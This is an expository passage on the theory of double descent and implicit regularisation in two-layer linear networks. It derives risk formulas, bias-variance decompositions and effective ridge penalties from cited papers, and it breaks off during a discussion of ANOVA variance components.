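# Two-layer linear networks as solvable models of double descent and implicit regularisation

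## Double descent, bias and variance, and the two-layer linear network

A neural network turns an input, which is a list of numbers, into an output by passing it through layers of adjustable weights. In most networks, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function, called the activation function, to every entry of the result. A two-layer linear network has no activation function. It multiplies its input by two matrices in turn, so it computes a linear function, as ordinary linear regression does. Theorists study it because they can often calculate its error on new data exactly, while training it still involves some of the difficulties of training real networks.

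Researchers have used the two-layer linear network mainly to understand double descent and implicit regularisation. In double descent, error on new data falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can only just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Textbook statistics leads people to expect only the first fall and the rise. The same shape can appear as the number of training samples or the training time grows. A model past the peak can fit its training data exactly in infinitely many ways. Implicit regularisation is a preference among these fits that comes from the training method, the parametrisation and the starting weights, with no penalty term in the loss.

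### The network and its training

Let the input x have d coordinates and let the hidden layer have width h. The first layer is an h × d matrix W, the second a vector a of length h, and the network computes

f(x) = aᵀWx.

For several outputs, a matrix A replaces the vector, and f(x) = AWx. Liao and Mahoney (2026) define the standard single-hidden-layer network in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, and setting its activation function to φ(t) = t gives this model.

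The network computes f(x) = βᵀx, where β = Wᵀa, so it is a linear function with d coefficients at any width h. With one output, h = 1 is enough to represent every linear function, because the single row of W can be β and a can be 1. With several outputs the width can matter, because the product AW has rank at most h, so a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output cannot represent every linear map. The single-output network has h(d + 1) weights for d coefficients, so many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, doubling a and halving W leaves the function unchanged.

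This redundancy makes the loss non-convex. Take d = h = 1 and one training example with x = 1 and y = 1. The squared-error loss is then ½(1 − aw)², which is zero at a = w = 1 and at a = w = −1 but equals ½ halfway between them, at the origin. A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. The origin is a saddle point because the gradient there is zero, and the loss falls if a and w move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs. The loss is a parabola in the product β = aw, so the non-convexity comes entirely from writing β as a product of two parameters.

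Training changes as well. Let X be the n × d data matrix, with one training input per row, and y the vector of n labels. The loss is ½‖y − Xβ‖², and its downhill direction with respect to β is g = Xᵀ(y − Xβ). Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, one-layer regression follows dβ/dt = g, a linear equation. In the two-layer network the weights follow da/dt = Wg and dW/dt = agᵀ, and the product rule gives

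dβ/dt = (‖a‖²I + WᵀW)g.

The matrix in brackets depends on the current weights, which makes the equation nonlinear even though the function is linear. In the one-dimensional example with a = w, the equation becomes dβ/dt = 2β(1 − β), the logistic equation. From small starting weights, β barely moves at first, then climbs quickly and levels off, whereas in a one-layer model it changes fastest at the start and then slows.

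### Risk, bias, variance and the minimum-norm solution

Suppose each label is β*ᵀx plus independent noise of variance σ², where β* is the true coefficient vector and r² is its squared length. Suppose also that the inputs x are isotropic Gaussian, meaning their d coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The risk of a fitted vector β̂ is its expected squared error on new inputs, excluding label noise, which here equals ‖β̂ − β*‖². Some papers instead plot the test error, which is the risk plus σ².

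Suppose we train repeatedly, with fresh noise in the labels each time. The bias is the squared error of the average predictor, the variance is the average squared deviation of the predictors from that average, and the two add up to the risk. The baseline figures below average over label noise with the training inputs held fixed. Other authors also average over the inputs, which moves part of the bias into the variance without changing the risk. For decades the usual teaching was that a larger model has lower bias but higher variance, which implies a U-shaped error curve. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the claim for neural networks to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, who wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance".

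The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model has just enough freedom in its trainable parameters to fit its training data exactly. In one-layer regression, this happens when the number of coefficients d equals the number of samples n. Least squares has a single solution below the threshold, but above it infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. The natural choice among them is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest Euclidean length.

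If gradient descent starts from zero, it converges to the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training data perfectly. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the short proof. Every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the coefficient vector, so the vector stays in the space those inputs span. Only one perfect fit lies in that space, and it is the shortest.

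Training never changes any part of the starting weights outside the span of the training inputs, because no gradient acts on it. In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, Krogh and Hertz showed how this affects a one-layer network with n < d and no label noise. Random starting weights whose squared length is w₀² times that of the true vector multiply the final error by 1 + w₀², compared with starting from zero. This is about the simplest case of implicit regularisation. The conclusion is less secure for the two-layer network, because the factor WᵀW in its training equation can turn the gradient out of the span of the inputs, and where the weights end up then depends on how they began.

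### Where double descent came from

The peak was observed before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to experiments published in 1989 by Vallet and colleagues, who trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and plotted the error against the number of samples. In 1990 Opper and colleagues gave what Loog's group regard as the first theoretical result, a proof that in certain settings, as the dimension goes to infinity, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as n/d moves away from 1. In Krogh and Hertz's analysis from the same year, the error due to noise in the learning process grows without limit as the number of examples falls towards the number of inputs. Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000, plotting the error against the number of features instead of samples.

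Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the term "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018, published in a journal in 2019). They first demonstrated it with random Fourier features, which amount to a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer. With 10,000 training images of handwritten digits, the test error peaked at 10,000 features and then fell below its lowest value before the peak. They also reported the pattern for trained two-layer networks and random forests.

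Belkin's group thought that earlier researchers might have missed the curve because classical linear statistics works with a small, fixed set of features, and because the richer methods of nonparametric statistics nearly always include some regularisation, which flattens the peak. Loog's group objected that researchers had seen it repeatedly, though they granted that the new findings went well beyond minimum-norm regression. The objection seems right about the peak, but the earlier literature lacked the breadth of the new findings and the claim that the second descent often ends lower than the first. Several of the old papers also found that the support vector machine and its relatives, which choose the boundary with the widest margin, improved steadily with no peak, so the fitting rule matters as well as the size of the model.

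### The one-layer baseline

For isotropic inputs and minimum-norm least squares, the risk has a closed form in the proportional limit, in which n and d go to infinity with their ratio fixed. In the form that Hastie and colleagues give, it is

σ²(d/n)/(1 − d/n) when d < n,

r²(1 − n/d) + σ²/(d/n − 1) when d > n.

Below the threshold, all the risk is variance. Above it, a bias term appears because the n training inputs span only an n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, and the fitted vector has no component outside that subspace. The subspace is randomly oriented, so on average it captures a fraction n/d of the squared length of β*. The remainder, r²(1 − n/d), is the bias term. Above the threshold, the variance shrinks as d grows.

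With r² = 1 and σ² = 1/16, the signal is sixteen times as strong as the noise, and always predicting zero gives a risk of 1.

| d/n | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 4/3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

The risk diverges at d = n, falls to a local minimum of 0.44 at d/n = 4/3, and then rises towards 1 as the bias comes to dominate. When the noise is at least as strong as the signal, there is no such minimum. The risk for d > n then falls towards r² from above, so the fit is always worse than predicting zero.

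The baseline's risk peaks and then falls again, but this gives no reason to prefer a large model, because the risk is lowest at small d/n, deep in the classical regime. Hastie and colleagues show that changing the data can move the minimum past the threshold, for example when the inputs share a low-dimensional structure that aligns with β*. They also show that the minimum never moves past the threshold when the inputs are isotropic and the model includes every relevant variable.

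For Gaussian inputs, very little of this depends on the infinite limit. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact expected risk at any finite size. The variance is σ²d/(n − d − 1) below the threshold and σ²n/(d − n − 1) above it, which differs from the limit only by the 1 in the denominator. The expected risk is infinite at d = n − 1, d = n and d = n + 1. Any single training run still gives a finite error, but very large errors are common enough to make the average infinite.

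### Why the peak sits at d = n

The variance comes from the noise that the fitted vector absorbs. It equals σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values s of the data matrix. Each singular value measures how much the training inputs vary, in total, along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the inputs hardly vary along a direction, s is small, and the coefficients must move a distance e/s along it to match an error of size e in the labels, so one tiny singular value is enough to make the fit very inaccurate.

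The nonzero singular values s of a large Gaussian data matrix with n samples in d dimensions fill the range from |√d − √n| to √d + √n. Krogh and Hertz's calculation relies on the same spectrum. With d = 1,000, the smallest singular value is about 9.3 at 500 samples, about 1.5 at 909, and close to zero at 1,000. The sum of 1/s² rises from 1 at 500 samples to 10 at 909, then diverges as n approaches 1,000.

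Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, considers samples added one at a time to explain why additional data can create small singular values. While n is below d, each new input adds one direction to the span, and the input's component in that direction has squared length of about d − n. When n is small, this is nearly the whole input. With d = 1,000 and 999 samples already included, the next input has a squared length of about 1,000, of which only about 1 is new. The fit has to match the new label exactly, including its noise, and can adjust only along a direction in which the input barely extends. Past d = n, no new directions remain, so further samples measure the existing ones again and the smallest singular value grows.

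*Double Descent Demystified* (2023) identifies three conditions that must all hold for the peak to appear: the training inputs vary only slightly in some direction (a small singular value), new inputs vary substantially in that direction, and the label errors left by even the best linear model fall along it. Experiments on three public datasets, covering life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes, showed a sharp spike at the threshold. Removing any one condition, for example by cutting off the small singular values, removed the spike. A ridge penalty, which penalises the squared size of the weights, has much the same effect. In Liao and Mahoney's simulations with d = 512, the peak remained with a penalty of 0.00001 but was largely flattened with a penalty of 0.1.

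The third ingredient explains why the baseline has no peak when σ = 0. The risk is then r²(1 − n/d), which falls steadily to zero as n approaches d. But the leftover errors need not be random. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) fits polynomials to 51 noiseless samples of the smooth function tanh(10x) and still gets a double descent as the degree rises, because a polynomial of moderate degree cannot match that function exactly.

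### More samples, higher risk

The formula depends only on the ratio of d to n, so the table also describes a fixed problem with a growing dataset. With d fixed at 1,000, the risk falls from 0.56 with 500 samples to 0.44 with 750, but with 909 it is 0.72 and still rising. With 1,111 samples it is back to 0.56, the same as with 500, and with 2,000 it is 0.06.

Below the threshold, an extra sample lowers the bias by r²/d and raises the variance by about σ²d/(d − n)². The increase in variance exceeds the reduction in bias once n passes d(1 − σ/r), so from there to n = d every added sample raises the expected risk. In the worked example σ/r = 1/4, so the risk rises over the last quarter of the range from n = 0 to n = d. In Nakkiran's simulation, with d = 1,000, r = 1 and σ = 0.1, the risk rises between 900 and 1,000 samples, and the average of 50 trials followed the theoretical curve closely.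 If the noise is as strong as the signal (σ = r), the risk rises from the first sample.

The additional data still contain information. Someone with 909 samples could improve the minimum-norm least-squares fit by discarding 159 of them, or could keep them all and add a well-chosen ridge penalty. Hastie and colleagues prove that, in this setting, ridge regression with the best-tuned penalty outperforms the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of d to n.

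### Width without a change of task

Most interest in double descent concerns the size of the model, which one-layer regression is poorly suited to studying. It has one coefficient per input coordinate, so the number of parameters cannot change unless the input dimension does. Moving down the table from d/n = 2 to d/n = 5 with n fixed compares two different problems, the second with two and a half times as many unknown coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples. Part of the rise in risk from 0.56 to 0.82 comes from the problem being harder, and the formula does not separate this from the effect of a bigger model.

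Belkin, Hsu and Xu avoid this by fixing the task and varying how many of its variables the model may use. In their example, the label depends on 100 variables, there are 40 samples, the signal strength is 1 and the noise variance is 1/25. The model uses a random subset of p variables. The risk starts at 1 with no variables, rises until the threshold at p = 40, and then falls to 0.63 with all 100, so the largest model has the lowest risk. This result depends on choosing the variables at random. When they are added in order of importance, the best size is at or below the number of samples, as classical theory predicts. Small models in this scheme also have a particular disadvantage, because they lack some of the inputs entirely.

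A hidden layer provides a cleaner way to vary model size. In f(x) = aᵀWx, the width h can take any value without changing the inputs, the true coefficients or the noise, and every hidden unit receives the whole input. If W is random and fixed and only a is trained, the model has exactly h trainable parameters.

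## Risk and width when the first layer is random and fixed

Suppose the entries of W are independent Gaussian draws that never change, and training adjusts only the second layer a, by gradient flow from a = 0. The training equation for β then becomes

dβ/dt = WᵀWg.

The matrix WᵀW is now constant, so the equation is linear and the problem is ordinary least squares with the h hidden values Wx in place of the d inputs. Gradient flow from zero again converges to the minimum-norm solution, but the minimum-norm a need not give the minimum-norm β, which matters when h exceeds the number of samples. The overall scale of W does not change the fitted β, because doubling W halves the fitted a.

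*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) describes this as the simplest solvable model in which the number of parameters is separate from the input dimension. The paper concedes that the model is very limited as a neural network, but one can also interpret the d coordinates as a large collection of abstract features. A model of finite size then captures only h random combinations of them.

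### The risk at every width

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, calculated the risk in the proportional limit for isotropic Gaussian inputs and a linear target. Their theorem has three formulas. If the hidden layer is narrower than both the sample size and the input (h < n and h < d), the risk is

r²(1 − h/d)/(1 − h/n) + σ²(h/n)/(1 − h/n).

If there are more samples than input coordinates (d < n) and the hidden layer is wider than the input (h > d), it is

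σ²(d/n)/(1 − d/n).

If there are fewer samples than input coordinates (d > n) and the hidden layer is wider than the number of samples (h > n), it is

r²(1 − n/d)/(1 − n/h) + σ²[1/(d/n − 1) + 1/(h/n − 1)].

In each formula, the r² term is the bias and the σ² term is the variance when we average only over label noise and hold the inputs and W fixed.

The second formula does not contain h. Once h exceeds d, the rows of W span the input space, so the network can represent every linear function. When d < n, only one of these functions minimises the squared error, so training gives the same function at every such width. Further hidden units add entries to a but no new functions, so the network still cannot fit n noisy labels exactly. The risk therefore has no peak at h = n or at any other width when d < n, and double descent in width requires d > n.

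### Why narrow networks do badly

The first formula follows from ordinary regression theory. A network with h < d can only use the part of each input that lies in the h-dimensional subspace spanned by the rows of W. On average, this random subspace contains a fraction h/d of the squared length of β*, and the network cannot represent the remaining r²(1 − h/d).

That lost signal still affects the labels. Because the inputs are isotropic and Gaussian, the part of an input outside the subspace is independent of the part inside it. The lost signal therefore behaves just like additional label noise, with variance r²(1 − h/d). What remains is a regression with h coefficients, n samples and total noise variance σ² + r²(1 − h/d). By the one-layer formula, its coefficients contribute an error of

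[σ² + r²(1 − h/d)] × (h/n)/(1 − h/n).

The network also fails to predict the lost signal on new inputs, which adds r²(1 − h/d) to the risk. Adding the two contributions and collecting terms gives the first formula.

Hastie and colleagues make the same substitution for regression with unobserved variables, shrinking the signal to the observed fraction and adding the remainder to the noise. Below the threshold, a random hidden layer of width h therefore has the same limiting risk as a regression on h randomly chosen input variables, the model that Belkin and colleagues solved at finite size. Above the threshold, the limiting risks of the two models differ.

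### Why wide networks approach the minimum-norm solution

When both d and h exceed n, the network fits all n labels exactly. For any W, the component of β in the span of the training inputs is then b, the minimum-norm solution on the raw inputs.

The random first layer adds a second component, outside the span. To see how large it is, choose coordinates so that the first n directions span the training inputs, and split W into W₀, the h × n block that acts on those directions, and W₁, the h × (d − n) block that acts on the others. The network must find a vector a with W₀ᵀa = b, and gradient flow picks the shortest. On average over W₀, with entries of variance 1, its squared length is close to ‖b‖²/(h − n). The same a also produces coefficients W₁ᵀa in the other d − n directions. Since W₁ is independent of a, these are pure chance, and their total squared length is on average

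‖b‖²(d − n)/(h − n).

Hastie and colleagues give the average squared length of the minimum-norm solution as r²n/d + σ²/(d/n − 1). Putting this in for ‖b‖², the risk of the network comes out as the risk of the minimum-norm solution plus

[r²(1 − n/d) + σ²] × n/(h − n),

which agrees with the third formula. Ba and colleagues split the matrices in a similar way in their proof.

This form of the result makes the second descent easy to understand. When h is only slightly larger than n, W₀ is nearly singular, so a has to be very long to produce the right coefficients along the training inputs. A long a also puts large random coefficients in all the directions that the training data do not constrain. These cause no training error, but they cause test error as soon as a new input has a component there. More hidden units let the network reach b with a shorter a, and the stray coefficients shrink.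 In the limit of infinite width, WᵀW becomes proportional to the identity matrix, the stray coefficients vanish, and the network computes the minimum-norm solution on the raw inputs. (An orthogonal first layer at least as wide as the input achieves this at finite width.)

### A worked example

Take d/n = 2, r² = 1 and σ² = 1/16, so that predicting zero gives a risk of 1.

| h/n | Bias | Variance | Risk |
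|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 5.50 | 0.56 | 6.06 |
| 1.1 | 5.50 | 0.69 | 6.19 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The last row is the value for d/n = 2 in the one-layer baseline. The task is the same in every row, so the fall from 6.19 to 0.56 is due entirely to width.

Most of the peak here is bias. Unlike the baseline's peak, it would remain even with noiseless labels, because a narrow random layer loses part of the signal and so always leaves errors that the coefficients end up fitting. If we also averaged over the inputs and W, much of this bias would count as variance.

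In this example, the network also does worse than predicting zero at every width up to about 2.3n, which is more than twice the number of hidden units it needs to fit the data.

A random layer also gives a higher risk than a random choice of variables. In the model of Belkin and colleagues, using all d = 2n variables gives the minimum-norm risk of 0.56. A Gaussian hidden layer with h = d = 2n units gives 1.13, about twice as much. The network can still represent all the same functions, but the random layer stretches some directions of the input more than others, so the minimum-norm a corresponds to a worse β.

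Ba and colleagues simulated networks at the same signal-to-noise ratio of 16 for several values of d/n, and the measured risks followed the formula. Atanasov and colleagues derived the same three cases independently using the S-transform, a tool from random matrix theory, and checked them against simulations with 25 training sets and 25 random first layers. Their method also covers networks with several frozen random layers before the trained one. The risk then peaks when the narrowest layer has n units. Above that width, each frozen layer of width h adds a term proportional to n/(h − n), so extra frozen layers bring no benefit. In the worked example, adding a second frozen layer of width 4n raises the risk from 0.75 to 0.94.

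The formulas also give the risk as the number of samples n grows. With d = 1,000, h = 500, and the same signal and noise, the risk is 1 with no samples and 1.58 with 250. It diverges at 500, where n equals the width rather than the input dimension. It is still 1.06 with 1,000 samples and 0.69 with 2,000. It cannot fall below 0.5, because half of the signal lies outside the subspace that the hidden layer passes on.

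Ba and colleagues remark that the minimum-norm solution on the raw inputs, which they also obtain by training the first layer from zero, always does at least as well as the random layer. This is true for widths above n, since the extra term is positive, but not for some narrow networks. With d/n = 1.05 and the same noise, the minimum-norm solution is near the peak of its risk, at 1.30, whereas a random layer with n/10 units has a risk of 1.01. Such exceptions arise only when the minimum-norm solution is worse than predicting zero. A model that can barely predict anything then has an advantage, so these cases don't show that random layers are better in general.

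### A peak without a first descent

The table starts at 1.56, above the value of 1 for a network with no hidden units. This is not an accident of the chosen widths. Write u = h/n and differentiate the first formula with respect to u:

dR/du = [r²(1 − n/d) + σ²]/(1 − u)².

The numerator does not depend on the width, so the risk below the threshold either always increases or always decreases with width.

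With d > n, the numerator is positive, and the risk rises from r² at zero width to infinity at h = n. Belkin and colleagues call the first descent "degenerate" in their version of the model, because the best size below the threshold is zero. With d < n, the numerator is negative exactly when ordinary least squares on the raw inputs beats predicting zero. If the signal is sixteen times as strong as the noise, this happens when d/n is below 16/17. When the numerator is negative, the risk falls steadily until h = d and then stays constant. So with isotropic inputs the model produces a peak or a descent below the threshold, but never the textbook U followed by a peak.

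The risk curve is not U-shaped here because all directions of an isotropic input are equally useful. Each new hidden unit recovers the same amount of lost signal, r²/d, but a U-shaped curve requires early units to recover more than later ones.

### Unequal input variances

Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, studied the same network with inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The input has independent Gaussian coordinates with variances v₁, …, v_d, and β*ᵢ is the true coefficient on coordinate i. Correlated inputs reduce to this case by a rotation. The risk is the sum of vᵢ(β̂ᵢ − β*ᵢ)², so errors in high-variance directions matter more, and predicting zero has risk equal to the sum of vᵢβ*ᵢ².

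Bach's formulas use two measures of how many directions a penalised fit really uses, known as degrees of freedom:

df₁(κ) = Σ vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ),

df₂(κ) = Σ [vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ)]².

Ridge regression with penalty κ on unlimited data multiplies the true coefficient in direction i by vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ). A direction whose variance vᵢ is far above κ keeps nearly all of its coefficient and counts as about one degree of freedom, while one with variance far below κ counts as almost none. The sum of these factors, df₁, rises from 0 to d as κ falls from infinity to zero.

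### The effective penalty

First consider one-layer ridge regression, which minimises ‖y − Xβ‖²/n + λ‖β‖². With n samples and penalty λ, the fit behaves on average like a fit to unlimited data with a larger penalty κ(λ), which solves

λ = κ(1 − df₁(κ)/n).

Since κ appears on both sides of the relation once one solves for it, Bach and others call this a self-consistency equation.

A rough argument explains where the factor comes from. At the minimum, the gradient of the training loss balances the gradient of the penalty. The loss gradient is proportional to the training errors, which are about 1 − df₁(κ)/n times the errors on fresh data because the model has been fitted to the training labels. The loss gradient is therefore weaker than it would be with unlimited data, while the penalty gradient is not reduced. This has the same effect as using unlimited data and dividing the penalty by 1 −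 df₁(κ)/n. Atanasov and colleagues find that the factor by which the penalty grows measures the gap between training and test error in all the models they solve.

When all the variances equal 1, df₁(κ) = d/(1 + κ), and the equation becomes a quadratic with the solution

κ = ½[λ + d/n − 1 + √((λ + d/n − 1)² + 4λ)].

At d/n = 2, an explicit penalty of 0.1 acts like a penalty of 1.18, and removing it still leaves an effective penalty of 1. In general, when λ = 0 and d > n, κ is the positive value at which df₁(κ) = n. A fit to n samples can use at most n degrees of freedom, and the minimum-norm solution behaves as if it were penalised just enough to stay within that limit. In the isotropic case, the effective penalty shrinks the average coefficient by a factor of 1/(1 + κ) = n/d, which is the fraction of β* that lies in the span of the training inputs.

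Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney (2019), in *Exact expressions for double descent and implicit regularization via surrogate random design*, show that this correspondence can be exact at finite size. They replace independent sampling of the training inputs with a specially constructed random design that keeps its main properties. Under that design, the implicit bias of the unpenalised minimum-norm fit matches a ridge-penalised problem on the whole population. This is implicit regularisation in a fairly literal sense, though it comes partly from the shortage of data and only partly from choosing the minimum-norm solution.

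A random first layer of finite width increases the penalty a second time. Atanasov and colleagues obtain the two increases one after the other, averaging first over the data and then over W. If W has the scale at which WᵀW averages to the identity, and the ridge penalty λ applies to a, their equations combine into

λ = κ(1 − df₁(κ)/n)(1 − df₁(κ)/h).

Samples and hidden units enter this equation in the same way. As λ goes to zero, κ falls until df₁(κ) reaches the smaller of n and h, or falls to zero if d is smaller than both. These are the three cases of Ba and colleagues' theorem, in which the smallest of n, h and d limits what the network can learn.

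### Bias and variance with unequal variances

Let κ_h be the penalty at which df₁ = h, and κ_n the penalty at which df₁ = n. Define

A(κ) = Σ vᵢβ*ᵢ² κ/(vᵢ + κ).

For h below both n and d, Bach's result is

bias = A(κ_h)/(1 − h/n),

variance = σ²(h/n)/(1 − h/n).

A(κ_h) is the error that a network of width h would make even with unlimited data. It replaces the lost signal r²(1 − h/d) and acts as extra label noise for the same reason as before. The variance is unchanged, so below the threshold the shape of the input distribution affects only the bias.

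For n below both h and d, the penalty stays at κ_n however wide the network becomes, and

bias = Σ vᵢβ*ᵢ² [κ_n/(vᵢ + κ_n)]² / (1 − df₂(κ_n)/n) + A(κ_n) × n/(h − n),

variance = σ² [df₂(κ_n)/(n − df₂(κ_n)) + n/(h − n)].

The terms without h are the bias and variance of the minimum-norm solution on the raw inputs. The remaining terms have the same form as for isotropic inputs, with A(κ_n) in place of r²(1 − n/d), and they vanish as the width grows. When all variances are equal, both pairs of formulas reduce to those of Ba and colleagues.

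The U-shaped first part now becomes possible. Below the threshold, risk plus label noise equals [A(κ_h) + σ²]/(1 − h/n). An extra hidden unit lowers the numerator and also lowers the denominator, and the risk falls as long as the unit reduces A by more than

[A(κ_h) + σ²]/(n − h).

If a few directions have high variance and carry most of the signal, the first hidden units capture much of it and easily pass this test. Later units mostly add weak directions and fail it. The risk therefore falls at first, then rises to its peak at h = n.

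Bach simulated this with n = 200 samples in d = 400 dimensions and unequal variances. As the width increased, the risk on a single prediction problem fell, rose to a peak at 200 hidden units and fell again, in line with the formulas.

The whole curve can be worked out by hand for a simple input distribution of the same size. Of its 400 directions, 20 have variance 1 and carry nine-tenths of the signal, and the other 380 have variance 0.01 and carry the remaining tenth. The signal is scaled so that predicting zero gives a risk of 1. Bach's formulas give the following risks for weak noise (σ² = 1/16) and for noise as strong as the signal (σ² = 1).

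| h | Effective penalty κ | Risk, σ² = 1/16 | Risk, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1.22 |
| 180 | 0.014 | 1.26 | 9.70 |
| 220 | 0.011 | 1.38 | 11.79 |
| 400 | 0.011 | 0.25 | 2.23 |
| 800 | 0.011 | 0.17 | 1.52 |
| infinite | 0.011 | 0.13 | 1.16 |

With weak noise, the curve resembles the well-known double descent curve. The best small network has between 60 and 70 hidden units and a risk of 0.25. Past the peak, a network needs slightly more than 400 units to match that risk, and at infinite width the risk is about half as large. The weak directions help because together they carry some signal, and because the network can use them to fit the noise it has to fit with little harm, since errors in low-variance directions hardly affect predictions.

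With strong noise, the risk still descends a second time, but an infinitely wide network does worse than predicting zero. The best network has about 30 hidden units and a risk of 0.51. In this model, widening the random layer past the threshold always lowers the risk, at any noise level. Whether a wide network beats a well-chosen small one depends on the noise and on how the signal lines up with the high-variance directions.

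## Which source of randomness makes the variance peak

In the worked example with d/n = 2, most of the peak at h = n was bias. Other papers on the same network find that the bias never peaks and that the whole peak is variance. All these analyses give the same risk, but they split it differently into bias and variance because they average the predictor over different sources of randomness before comparing it with the truth.

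### Three ways to divide the same risk

Training this network involves three sources of randomness: the label noise, the training inputs X and the first layer W. Ba and colleagues average over the label noise only. Statisticians call this a fixed-design analysis because the inputs stay the same, and theorists still use it, for example in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024). In *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, Rocks and Mehta (2022) average over the whole training sample, inputs and noise, and hold only W fixed. They regard this as the textbook definition. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) average over both the sample and W.

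The table applies all three definitions to the earlier example (d/n = 2, r² = 1, σ² = 1/16, Gaussian W, no penalty). The variance is the rest of the risk.

| h/n | Risk | Bias, averaging over noise | Bias, averaging over noise and inputs | Bias, averaging over noise, inputs and W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 6.06 | 5.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 6.19 | 5.50 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
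| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| infinite | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging over the inputs is enough to remove the peak from the bias. Below the threshold, the signal that a narrow first layer loses acts like extra label noise. If the inputs are held fixed, this noise is the same each time we redraw the labels, so the errors it causes count as bias. If we redraw the inputs too, the noise changes and these errors cancel in the average, leaving only the lost signal, r²(1 − h/d), as bias. Above the threshold, the averaged bias is r²h(d − n)²/[d(dh − n²)], which keeps falling with width.

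Averaging over W as well gives r²(1 − h/d)² up to the threshold and r²(1 − n/d)² beyond it. With this averaging, the variance in the example rises from 1.00 at h/n = 0.5 to 5.94 at h/n = 1.1 and falls to 0.31 at infinite width.

These definitions are all valid but suit different purposes. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, argue that bias should measure the wrong assumptions built into a model. A larger model should make fewer of them, so a bias that rises to a peak is hard to interpret. They grant that the fixed-design variance has the advantage of being zero when there is no label noise. Yang and colleagues add that the fixed-design bias is hard to estimate in practice, because this would require several independent labels for the same inputs, which real datasets rarely contain. Estimating the random-design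 versions requires only networks trained on separate parts of the data.

### A hump in the variance with unlimited data

Yang and colleagues proved their main theorem for a Gaussian first layer, noiseless labels and n/d going to infinity. With r² = 1, a vanishing ridge penalty and h below d, it gives

bias = (1 − h/d)²,

variance = (h/d)(1 − h/d),

risk = 1 − h/d.

For h above d, all three are zero. The variance is largest at h = d/2, and a small penalty moves this maximum to a slightly narrower network.

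A short argument about projections gives the same result. With unlimited data and isotropic inputs, training finds the coefficient vector closest to β* among those the network can represent. This is Pβ*, where P is the projection onto the span of the rows of W. The distribution of a Gaussian W is rotationally invariant, so the average of P must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Since P always has trace h, its average is (h/d)I. The average predictor is therefore (h/d)β*, which determines the bias.

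The squared length of Pβ* is β*ᵀPβ*, which averages h/d. Subtracting the squared length of the average predictor, (h/d)², leaves the variance.

In *What Causes the Test Error?*, Lin and Dobriban (2020) compare this hump to the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. The comparison is exact if the network keeps h randomly chosen input variables instead of h random directions. Each true coefficient is then kept with probability h/d, so the variance is largest when h/d = 1/2.

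All of this variance comes from the random first layer, W. Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, every training sample leads to the same predictor once we fix W. The variance here therefore involves no sensitivity to the training data, although that is how people usually interpret variance.

The hump also produces no double descent, since the risk falls steadily to zero. Yang and colleagues propose that a falling bias and a single hump in the variance can add up to a falling risk, a double descent or a single peak, depending on their relative size. They report the same pattern of bias and variance in trained deep networks. The arithmetic is sound, but their theorem does not explain the double descent peak, because the hump in the theorem is at h = d/2 and the peak is at h = n. They also conjecture that regularisation brings the variance down in large models. Their own formula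 is evidence against this as a general explanation, because the variance falls beyond h = d/2 even as the penalty vanishes.

### Seven components of the variance

To find out what happens at h = n, one has to separate the sources of randomness with a finite sample. Lin and Dobriban do this with the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, a standard statistical method for dividing variation among several causes. Their first layer is orthogonal: its h rows are perpendicular and have length 1, which requires h ≤ d. They train the second layer by minimising

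‖y − XWᵀa‖²/n + λ‖a‖²,

and average over randomly drawn true coefficients β*.

Write s for the sampled inputs, l for the label noise and i for the initialisation, meaning the choice of W. The main effect V_s is the variance that remains when only the inputs change, after averaging over the noise and W:

V_s = Var(E[f(x) | X]).

V_l and V_i have the same form. The interaction V_si is what the inputs and W explain together beyond their separate effects:

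V_si = Var(E[f(x) | X, W]) − V_s − V_i.

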